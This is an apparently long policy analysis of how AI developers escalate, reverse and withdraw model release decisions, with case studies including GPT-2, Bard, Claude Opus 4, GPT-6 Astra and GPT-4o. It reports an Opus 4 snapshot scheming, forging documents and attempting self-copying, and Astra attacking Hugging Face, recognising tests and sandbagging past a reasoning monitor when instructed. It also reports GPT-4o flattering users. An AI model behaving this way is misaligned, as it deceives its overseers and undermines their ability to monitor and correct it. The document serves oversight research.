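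A party appeals if *qG* is greater than *c*, where *q* is the chance of winning, *G* the gain from winning and *c* the cost of the appeal. Suppose *q* is higher after a wrong decision than after a right one. If *c* falls between the two values of *qG*, parties appeal only the wrong decisions. Shavell noted that the state can use fees or subsidies to move *c* into that range.

The argument weakens when *G* is very large, as it can be for a product team that gains from every release, safe or not. The better reviewer in the table approves an unsafe proposal on appeal 2% of the time, so a team that knows its proposal is unsafe still gains by appealing if the release is worth more than 50 times the effort of the appeal. If an appeal takes a week of work and the release is worth a year of it, the team should appeal every refusal, and an appeal is then no evidence that the refusal was wrong.

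A company could respond by making appeals more expensive, for example by requiring new tests with each one. The tests would also improve the evidence, but the expense would favour the richest teams.

Either side in a civil court case can usually appeal. In an AI company, the team can appeal a refusal, but the people an approval might hurt are not there to appeal it. Someone has to do it for them, so it matters who in each company can object to an approval.

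### The chains at Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta

At OpenAI, an advisory group sends recommendations to the CEO, and a board committee sits above the CEO. The four other companies differ in what triggers escalation, who decides and who can block.

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4 of July 2026, centres on Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. They cover all its public models and the riskiest of those it uses internally. Anthropic's experts draft each report, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make what Anthropic calls the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or deploy. After they decide, Anthropic promptly informs the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors and has no financial stake in it.

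The timing of Risk Reports limits what the board can do, because they do not accompany each launch. However, Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If it has started using a risky model internally between reports, Anthropic must explain in its next report how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. Developers have rarely promised to review their own approvals in this way.

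The board and the Trust gain the power to block only when the argument for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the claim that a model adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose. Both must then explicitly approve the report. Anthropic escalates this decision because of the type of argument, regardless of the test scores. This is sensible because a company under competitive pressure will find the argument tempting, and a CEO is poorly placed to judge it neutrally.

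Anthropic also gives its employees several ways to object to an approval. At least 200 employees receive the full report, and all staff with regular clearance get a version with few redactions. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the Responsible Scaling Officer is not the only person who can receive these reports. At least one board member must be able to receive complaints about that officer. These channels partly fill the gap in Shavell's argument, but they are only for complaints that Anthropic broke its policy. An employee who thinks the company followed the policy and still made the wrong decision can only give feedback.

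Google fully assesses a new frontier model's capabilities before its first outside release. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a later version gets another full assessment only if it has meaningfully improved and Google believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. "Alert thresholds" show when a model may soon reach a dangerous level of ability. When a model reaches one, Google brings in experts and prepares a response, usually extra safeguards. If the experts conclude the model is still far from the dangerous level, Google may instead move the threshold. That is reasonable when a test was too easy, but an outsider couldn't tell whether that was the reason or staff had explained away an inconvenient result.

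Google allows a model that has reached a dangerous level to go to outside customers only after the "appropriate governance function" accepts the residual risk. Google does not identify this body or say who sits on it. Its one-paragraph section on governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures" but does not describe them. The body can block a release by withholding approval, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is independent of the product teams or whether an executive can overrule it.

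Google also treats marginal risk differently from Anthropic. It counts the safeguards on competitors' models as an ordinary factor in its risk assessment and describes no extra approval for cases that depend on them. Small releases to trusted testers can skip the full assessment if the governance body finds the risk acceptable.

Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), Microsoft starts with general tests of a model's ability and runs deeper ones if the results suggest that the model is near the frontier in a dangerous area. Staff then write a recommendation for the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, who decide. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* examined twelve companies and found that only Microsoft explicitly designated risk owners. It also found Microsoft the strongest on internal audit, though the company's audit commitment may cover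 only whether staff followed the procedure. Microsoft has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, but that person's role in these decisions is unclear from Microsoft's framework.

Meta published its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April 2026. According to *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the company tests models before and after it applies safeguards, releases only those that meet the framework's standards, and now publishes reports that explain each decision and the limits of its tests. The framework has a section on governance, as its predecessor did. Under the predecessor, Meta involved leaders from several disciplines in assessing risk and took into account whether it planned an internal, limited or full release. A leadership team could then ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve the model. Those leaders could bring in expertise that a product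 team lacks, but nothing in the arrangement made them independent of Meta's commercial aims.

### How the escalation rules scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the companies' frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It first appeared in December 2025, so most of its scores apply to versions that the companies have since replaced. These are the scores closest to the question of who decides and who can object:

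| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for go/no-go decisions | 75% | 75% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Escalation procedures for incidents | 50% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| People who can challenge management | 25% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Board committee that oversees risk | 25% | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 0% |

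The escalation scores cover what a company will do after an incident, such as limiting the harm and informing others, not how a disputed release moves from one reviewer to the next. The chipmaker NVIDIA had the top score, 75%, largely because it promised regular safety drills. Google's and Microsoft's scores of zero are therefore no evidence that difficult release decisions stay with their lowest-level reviewers.

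The first row is more relevant to releases, and most companies did fairly well on it. They did much worse on who could challenge the decision. The SaferAI researchers found that CEOs usually kept substantial discretion over releases without enough challenge from the board. The researchers scored only what the companies had written down, and acknowledged that practice could be better or worse. A company might have a forceful internal critic whom no document mentions, but an outsider has no reason to rely on one, and the critic's successor may be less forceful.

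### The board that some versions of GPT-4 went around

Reviewers can block a release only if it reaches them. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review OpenAI's most capable models before either company released them. At least one version of GPT-4 reached users without the board's approval.

In June 2024 Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* reported an account by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Kokotajlo said that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly tested a version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that the safety board had not approved the test, and that it did nothing to stop a wider release after it found out.

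Microsoft first denied this and said the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, its spokesman confirmed that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. He said they received approval later.

*The Optimist* (2025), by *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, describes two more episodes. In the winter of 2022, by her account, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told the company's directors that the joint board had approved three new GPT-4 features. One of the directors, Helen Toner, asked for the documents and found approval for only one. Altman later told Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department thought GPT-4 Turbo did not need to go to the joint board. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who told her he had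 not said so.

OpenAI has replied publicly in general terms. It told the *Times* that it was proud of its safety record. When Toner publicly criticised Altman in May 2024, OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, cited an outside review which had concluded that the directors did not dismiss Altman in 2023 over concerns about product safety. That conclusion may be true, but it does not settle whether the features had approval.

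The evidence for the Indian test is strong, because Microsoft admitted the main point against its own interest. Hagey's account relies on people who had fallen out with Altman, and the argument over GPT-4 Turbo may have begun as an honest misunderstanding. None of the accounts shows that the versions involved were dangerous.

Still, all three depend on whether a release had to go to the board, or had already gone, and someone decided that before the board could weigh any evidence. The people who run a small test in one country may not think of it as a release. Approval after the test has begun is also a weaker check, because refusing then would mean withdrawing something people already use.

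### METR's reviews of Anthropic

An outside reviewer is easier to keep independent. The most detailed public examples of outside review are METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports, which assess whether a model might secretly work against the people who use or oversee it.

Anthropic wrote these reports because its own threshold had become hard to apply. Its earlier policy required a detailed argument about such risks once a model could do the work of a junior AI researcher. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but said that ruling out that level was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. It had promised to write a report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on that judgment alone.

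METR reviewed a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 in October 2025 and the report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. Both times it agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it disagreed with parts of the reasoning and evidence. In the second review, for example, it was concerned that the model could sometimes tell when it was being tested, which would make its good behaviour in those tests less reassuring.

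These disagreements are arguably more informative than the agreement, because two reviewers can agree by sharing a mistake, especially when one supplied most of the evidence. METR found weak steps in an argument whose conclusion it accepted, so it was doing more than copying. It had expertise and some access and independence, but it had no authority over the release and published both reviews after the models had gone on sale.

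Anthropic has since written outside review into its policy, with limits. It must commission a review if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report omits information readers need to judge the risk. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request a review at any time, and it must approve the reviewers. The reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there.

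The reviewers see the report with almost no redactions and have about 30 days to publish their comments. Apart from confidential details, they can publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them. None of the twelve frameworks in the SaferAI study had provided for that freedom. But the reviewers receive the report at about the same time as the board, after the CEO has approved it, so their comments may arrive too late to affect the decision. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

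### Testing by the US government

A government can have both expertise and authority. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security, and officials began work on a process for testing models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, is largely responsible for the testing.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Anthropic's promise to give designated officials early access to models that are a real advance in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that they could test both before a broad release. Anthropic also promised the testers computing power and staff to work alongside them. By then, CAISI had tested the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, before and after Anthropic strengthened them, and found them "extraordinarily strong" in Anthropic's words. Because this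 is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's findings, it deserves less weight than a report from CAISI itself would.

By that August, officials had briefed some companies on a framework, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that the companies still did not know how long a review would take, who would carry it out or what the government hoped to learn. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it would delay Astra, so the company made that decision itself.

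Anthropic hoped to develop a shared testing standard with the government and described it as voluntary, though it also called for binding rules. The government can stop a model by other means, as it showed in June when export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. If officials can do this without waiting for CAISI's test results, better testing may not lead to better decisions.

### Embedded evaluators and auditors

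Outside reviewers usually see a finished report or a nearly finished model. An evaluator working inside the company could see the evidence as it comes in, including tests that staff ran but left out of the report. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such evaluators for the whole industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026 and committed Anthropic to the plan without waiting for others. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

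Embedded evaluators would have far more time and access than METR had for its reviews. Their independence is less certain, because people who share an office with a team for a year may come to see its problems as the team does. Some bank supervisors rotate their examiners for this reason. The pledge would also be stronger if evaluators could publish without the company's consent, or require it to take a disputed release to the board. Without such a right, their findings would go to the same executives who now make release decisions.

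The Associated Press reported that on 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a broader agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Microsoft did not sign. In early October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

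The auditors' contribution will depend on what they audit. The yearly outside review in Anthropic's policy covers whether the company followed its procedures, "not substantive outcomes". An auditor with that brief could discover that a release had bypassed its safety board, as the Indian test of GPT-4 did, but would not assess whether a release that followed every step correctly was dangerous. The accord is also voluntary, so a company that dismissed its auditor would break a public promise but no legal duty under the accord.

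## Reversal: what can change between a refusal and a later approval

When a company refuses a release and approves it two months later, sometimes somebody has given in to pressure, as outsiders often assume. The developers may also have fixed the problem, or the two decisions may have been about different releases.

### What counts as a reversal

A reversal has to contradict an earlier decision on the same release, and not every approval that follows a refusal does so. Suppose a company's reviewers refuse to let the public use a model because it helps too readily with hacking. Three later events could look like reversals without being one:

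- The reviewers said they would approve the model once it refused 95% of hacking requests, and now it does. The approval carries out their first decision.
- The company releases the model only to security firms it has vetted. Its refusal of a public release still stands.
- The developers retrain the model and submit the new version. The reviewers are now judging a different model, even if the company sells it under the same name.

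A company may hold a release without saying what would end the hold, so nobody can check whether it met its own conditions. Retraining may change a model a great deal or hardly at all. A company may also reverse a refusal gradually, without any single decision that contradicts it, by widening a release from a few vetted firms until it amounts to the public release that the reviewers refused.

### Five things that can differ

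Under the rule from the start of this reference, a reviewer who considers a missed danger 99 times as bad as a false alarm should hold any release with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. Suppose a reviewer working to that limit puts the probability at 3% and refuses. Any of these changes could produce an approval:

1. The model or its safeguards. New safeguards remove the danger in four cases out of five, so the probability falls to 0.6%.
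2. The evidence. The model is the same, but a better test shows that it can do less than the reviewer feared, and the estimate falls to 0.5%.
3. The standard. The company decides that a missed danger is only 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The limit rises to 5%, so a 3% risk is acceptable.
4. The interests or pressure on the reviewer. The official limit is still 1%, but the reviewer will anger the chief executive if the launch slips. A reviewer who therefore treats a false alarm as five times as bad as it is will act as if the limit were 4.8%.
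5. Chance. Careful reviewers would give this file anything from 0.5% to 5%. The first happened to be cautious and the second did not.

New safeguards and new evidence are good reasons to reverse a refusal, but pressure and chance never are. Safeguards make a release less dangerous, whereas evidence only changes what the reviewers know about it. A new standard is harder to judge, because whether it justifies a reversal depends on the argument for it.

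Several things can change at once. Suppose new safeguards lower the risk from 3% to 1.5% while the company raises its limit from 1% to 2%. Neither change would have been enough alone, but together they allow the release. The company could truthfully announce that it had improved the safeguards without telling readers that the old limit would still have blocked the release.

Anything that was the same at both decisions cannot, on its own, explain why they differed. A company that refused a release in March and approved it in May wanted revenue both times, so a commercial motive is a good explanation for the reversal only if it grew stronger or affected how the company treated something else that changed.

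### GPT-2: better evidence and a new default

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write realistic paragraphs of text, but withheld the full version, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" (announcement quoted in ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model*, 2019). One fear was that people would use the model to generate fake news, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

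OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. It published a version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) in February, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. The full version, with 1.5 billion, followed on 5 November. OpenAI expected larger versions to write more reliably and so be more open to misuse. In a paper quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model*, it explained that the delays gave it time to analyse the risks and learn from the smaller versions.

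By November OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although people had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the score for the 774-million-parameter version. OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to release the full model. OpenAI had also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but did not consider the detector accurate enough to rely on alone.

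OpenAI published less reassuring findings alongside the favourable ones. People found GPT-2's text convincing, the model could be retrained for misuse, and text from larger versions was harder to detect.

OpenAI had been monitoring how people used the smaller versions, but it acknowledged that it could not know about every threat, so the lack of observed misuse was weaker evidence of safety than it may sound. Suppose OpenAI initially estimated a 20% chance that the full model was dangerous. If it had a 50% chance of spotting misuse when the model was dangerous, seeing none would lower that estimate to 11%. With only a 10% chance of spotting it, the estimate would fall to 18%.

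OpenAI had also changed its default from withholding the full model to releasing it, and did so before most of this evidence was published. It withheld the model in February. By August it planned to release it "in a few months" unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind, according to its six-month follow-up, *GPT-2*.

Other organisations had meanwhile published larger models, so withholding GPT-2 achieved less than it had in February. But OpenAI's *GPT-2* (2019), the November announcement, gave a different reason for keeping to the plan, which was to provide a test case of a full staged release. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, had told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that OpenAI was creating one. The aim was reasonable, but it gave OpenAI a mild interest in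 reaching the last stage. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

GPT-2 is close to a true reversal, since OpenAI eventually published the same model it had withheld. The company made both decisions itself, more than four years before it created the Safety Advisory Group. It did not say in its announcements how serious a finding it would have taken to stop the last stage of the release, or whether any staff objected.

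### Bard: a disputed overruling

Google opened Bard, its competitor to ChatGPT, to the public in March 2023. Bloomberg reported the following month that Jen Gennai, who led the company's responsible innovation team, had overruled a risk evaluation by members of her team, who concluded that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Employees who tried the chatbot had warned that it gave dangerous advice about scuba diving and landing a plane.

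The *New York Times* had published a similar account earlier in April. According to its sources, two reviewers recommended blocking the release, and Gennai edited their document to remove the recommendation and play down the risks.

Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She told Bloomberg that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and escalated the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. She said those leaders approved a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. She told the *Times* that the reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment, and that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions.

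These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Gennai could have both added risks to the document and removed the recommendation. The most important question is whether the senior leaders knew that the reviewers wanted to block the launch. If they knew, they overruled the reviewers with full knowledge of the case against launching. Otherwise, they may have thought that no specialist objected, and much of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority would then have belonged to whoever edited the document.

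Competitive pressure is a plausible explanation. ChatGPT had become very popular over the winter, and Microsoft had added a rival chatbot to Bing in February. But the leaders may have sincerely judged that a chatbot labelled as an experiment, with a waiting list, would do little harm. Bad advice from a chatbot can injure someone, but that harm is much less severe than the mass casualties that later frameworks were written to prevent.

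Google has not published either version of the document, so outsiders cannot compare them. It is also unclear which guardrails, if any, Google added after the reviewers had finished. If it added several, the reversal may be partly because Bard was safer at launch than when the reviewers assessed it. The case that pressure caused the reversal is much stronger if Google added none.

### Claude Opus 4: advice about an earlier version

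Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, an early snapshot of the model saved partway through its development. Apollo advised against deploying that snapshot, either to customers or inside Anthropic.

Apollo's reason was that the snapshot schemed and deceived at very high rates when deception would help it reach its goal. In some tests it forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-copying programs, all to undermine its developers' intentions. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. The tests put the model in extreme situations, so they could not show how often it would behave this way in ordinary use.

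Anthropic published the advice in the system card. It explained that the snapshot was far too willing to follow harmful instructions in a system prompt, the standing instructions a business gives a model before customers use it. Anthropic had accidentally left out training examples meant to prevent this. It restored the examples, trained the model further, and reported that its own tests of later versions showed the problem largely solved.

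Releasing Claude Opus 4 was therefore a new decision about a changed model, and it did not contradict Apollo. Apollo had expertise and independence but no authority over the release. Anthropic's leaders made the final decision. Deception was not one of the capability thresholds in the company's policy, so they had to rely on their own judgment about Apollo's concern.

The system card does not report any test by Apollo of the version that Anthropic released. In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI reported that the released Claude Opus 4 and models from several other companies sometimes acted covertly in controlled tests. That study came four months after the release and used different tests, so it cannot show how much the model had improved since the snapshot.

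Anthropic could have closed most of this gap by asking Apollo to repeat its original tests on the final version. With the same tests and reviewer, any large improvement would probably have come from changes to the model. The result would not have been conclusive, since a model can learn to recognise a test and behave well only during it, but it would have been much better evidence than the developer's own checks of the repair.

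### GPT-6 Astra: a worse finding and stronger safeguards

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, was Critical in cybersecurity. Under its framework, a model is Critical in this area if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

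OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the finding the next day. The company expanded its tests of Astra's safeguards and paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. It was applying the "cannot rule out" rule to a model still in development.

A second hold overlapped with this one. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who attributed Astra's delay partly to the pause after Hugging Face and partly to extra safety work. The Critical finding therefore explains only part of the delay.

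Further testing made the finding more serious. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but it may have seen some of those flaws in training. So OpenAI built a version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did well on that too, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), staff also had Astra attack a widely used browser in a laboratory, without advice on how to do it, and it broke in after 29 hours. When the staff realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, they asked Astra to attack the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a protected operating system from an ordinary user account in less than 12 hours.

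The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws, while OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own tests used different targets and let Astra work with up to 64 sub-agents, so both results can be right. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical.

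OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. The safeguards and the terms of the release had changed. New evidence about Astra's hacking ability cannot explain the approval, because that evidence was a reason not to release it.

In one set of tests with prompts designed to get past its safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added classifiers that block dangerous answers and monitors that can stop the model if it starts acting without permission. At first, OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and it planned to extend access to more vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

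With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write an exploit that proves a flaw is real, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue. The limit therefore left the public with a much weaker hacking tool than the one OpenAI had rated as Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* noted that the limits would also block some legitimate work by people trying to repair their own systems.

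Whether OpenAI met the conditions of its own hold is harder to establish, because in August it announced no measurable test for ending the hold. Its 2025 framework required it to specify adequate safeguards before developing a Critical model further, but the appendix gives examples only for the lower, High level. OpenAI could fairly argue that it specified the missing safeguards in August and September. But an outsider cannot tell whether it set the standard for adequate safeguards before or after it knew what its own could do.

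The evidence that the safeguards work is also stronger for misuse by people than for misbehaviour by Astra. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking nearby systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra never did. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review of the system card posted on the forum LessWrong, accepted the Critical rating but argued that the score of zero should worry people because Astra may have recognised a trap. OpenAI's figures give this some support. In tasks that were not originally tests, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

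Monitoring was meant to catch what training missed, but it also had weaknesses. When OpenAI told Astra to answer questions about dangerous knowledge badly on purpose and hide this, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI disclosed this at launch and noted that it had instructed the model to evade the monitor. On 9 September it added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability in every setting. Two careful reviewers could have read this file and disagreed about whether to release Astra, so chance may also have played a part.

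OpenAI also faced commercial pressure. Forlini reported that the company saw defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue. But it presumably wanted that revenue in August too, when it held the model back, and it later shelved the planned release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Commercial pressure may have shortened the hold, but there is no public evidence that it did.

OpenAI's leadership made the final decision, informed by a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI published a summary of the safeguards report that the group used, but not the recommendation. Outsiders do not know whether the group had earlier asked for more, whether it was divided, or what part the board's committee played. According to the LessWrong review, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had completed standard testing with the US government, which asked for no changes.

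### When the standard changes

A company can also make a release acceptable by changing its rules. Anthropic had promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. In February 2026 it removed that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The news site Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

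Anthropic argued in its policy, as quoted by Axios, that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections. The developer that paused would fall behind less careful ones and lose influence over how the industry handles the most capable models. It would also have fewer advanced models on which to do safety research.

The argument is strongest when rivals are close behind and careless, and when the danger comes from misuse by customers, who could get similar help from a rival's model. It is weaker when the danger arises inside the developer's laboratory, because a rival's recklessness does not make the developer's own training and testing any safer. OpenAI's models, for example, broke out before their release and attacked Hugging Face during a test.

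Chris Painter, METR's policy director, worried in *TIME* that without fixed thresholds that could trigger a pause, danger might grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. An exception for close competition also removes the promise to pause when outsiders would most want to rely on it. The promise is most useful when pausing would hurt the company, since the company would hardly need a promise to make it pause otherwise.

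OpenAI's pauses in August show that a leading company can slow down alone. Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if its models' abilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called the pauses a reversal of OpenAI's and Anthropic's usual roles, because Anthropic had just said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. But a two-week pause is a poor test of Anthropic's argument, which is mostly about pauses long enough for a company to lose its lead.

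OpenAI's framework lets it lower its safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI's reasoning is similar here, arguing that such a release raises the risk to everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce that risk.

A rival's release can reduce the harm added by relaxing safeguards without eliminating it, as a small example shows. Suppose 100 attackers want help from an AI model. OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 of them and the other 5 succeed. Then a rival releases an equally capable model that stops only 20% of attackers. Of the 95 whom OpenAI stopped, 76 succeed with the rival's model, so 81 succeed in all. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards until they stop only 50, then 50 attackers succeed with its model and another 40 with the rival's, for a total of 90. Relaxing the safeguards therefore adds 9 successful attackers, compared with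 45 if the rival had not released its model.

If OpenAI goes from stopping *a* attackers to stopping *b*, the number of successful attackers rises by (*a* − *b*)*s*, where *s* is the share of attackers that the rival stops. This assumes that an attacker's success with one model does not depend on whether they succeed with the other. The increase is close to zero only if *s* is close to zero, which means the rival's safeguards barely work. The worse the rival's safeguards are, the easier it is for OpenAI to meet the clause's conditions on overall risk and on staying more protective than the rival.

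This creates a problem when several companies follow the same rule. Each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the most careless developer. Each step might add little risk, but together the steps could add a lot. OpenAI included the requirement to stay more protective than the rival in order to "avoid a race to the bottom on safety", but the most careless company would still determine how far the others could lower their safeguards.

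Other critics doubted OpenAI's motives. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) connected the clause to growing commercial pressure to release models quickly, and noted earlier accusations that OpenAI had lowered its standards and published its safety reports late. It also cited a court brief in which twelve former employees argued that OpenAI's planned restructuring would encourage it to cut more corners. These criticisms are a good reason to want someone other than the CEO to decide when to use the clause, though they don't show that it is wrong in principle. Anthropic requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a case that depends heavily on what competitors have already released, but OpenAI's clause has no such requirement.

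The clause does require a public announcement, along with information showing that OpenAI's safeguards are still stronger than the rival's. OpenAI did not invoke the clause when it explained Astra's release. If it ever invokes the clause and follows these terms, outsiders will at least know that the standard changed.

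## Approvals that were overruled or withdrawn

A company reconsidering a refusal has to rely mostly on tests because the public has not used the model, but once a model is on sale, its users produce new evidence every day. If a fault appears in 1 conversation in 10,000, a trial of 5,000 conversations has a 61% chance of missing it. If 500 million people then have one conversation each in the first week, the fault will appear about 50,000 times.

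Only released models produce this evidence, and users bear the harm that comes with it. Use can therefore expose a danger that reviewers missed, but a company that refuses to release a harmless model may never find out that it was harmless.

Withdrawing a model also harms users more than refusing it would have, because by then they have built work and habits around it. Let *W* be the loss from withdrawing a harmless model, *M* the loss from a missed danger as before, and *k* the share of *M* that withdrawal would still prevent. Withdrawing is better when the probability of danger is greater than *W*/(*W* + *kM*).

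In the running example, releasing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, so the highest acceptable chance of danger before launch is 1%. If withdrawing a harmless model is three times as bad as never releasing it, the limit after launch is about 3%, or nearly 6% if half the harm can no longer be prevented. A reviewer who sees a 2% chance of danger could therefore refuse a model before launch but leave it on sale afterwards without being inconsistent.

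Published weights are the extreme case, because people who have downloaded them can keep running the model whatever the developer decides. If withdrawal would prevent only 1% of the harm, the limit in this example is 75%. After OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025, a commentator named Roetzer told the Marketing AI Institute that nobody could have rolled back an open-source model. GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5 ran on servers that their developers or cloud partners controlled, so the companies could switch them off.

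### GPT-4o: good scores and uneasy testers

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the company came to approve a release that it regretted.

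Before launching the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's ability and behaviour, and expert staff talked to the model in what the company informally called "vibe checks". It also ran safety tests, but those that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Finally, it ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

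The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI considered whether these subjective doubts were enough on their own to withhold the update. It went ahead because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

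The favourable A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI judged the test using the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users that it had partly trained the update on. The company believes that training on these ratings, along with other changes, weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A model that had learned to please people would do well on the test whether or not it had become more useful. The expert testers judged the model differently, so their doubts deserved more weight than a simple count of favourable and unfavourable results would give them.

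The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the vibe checks. "Overrule" is a little strong, because OpenAI said the testers had doubts but did not say they had recommended against the launch.

People can also easily give vague doubts too much credit after a bad outcome. Suppose 5% of updates have a serious behavioural fault, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 15% of the sound ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has only about a 17% chance of being faulty. Holding every such update would delay a sound one about five times out of six, but it would still be worthwhile if a faulty release is more than about five times as bad as a needless delay. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but it did not say how often testers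 had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well.

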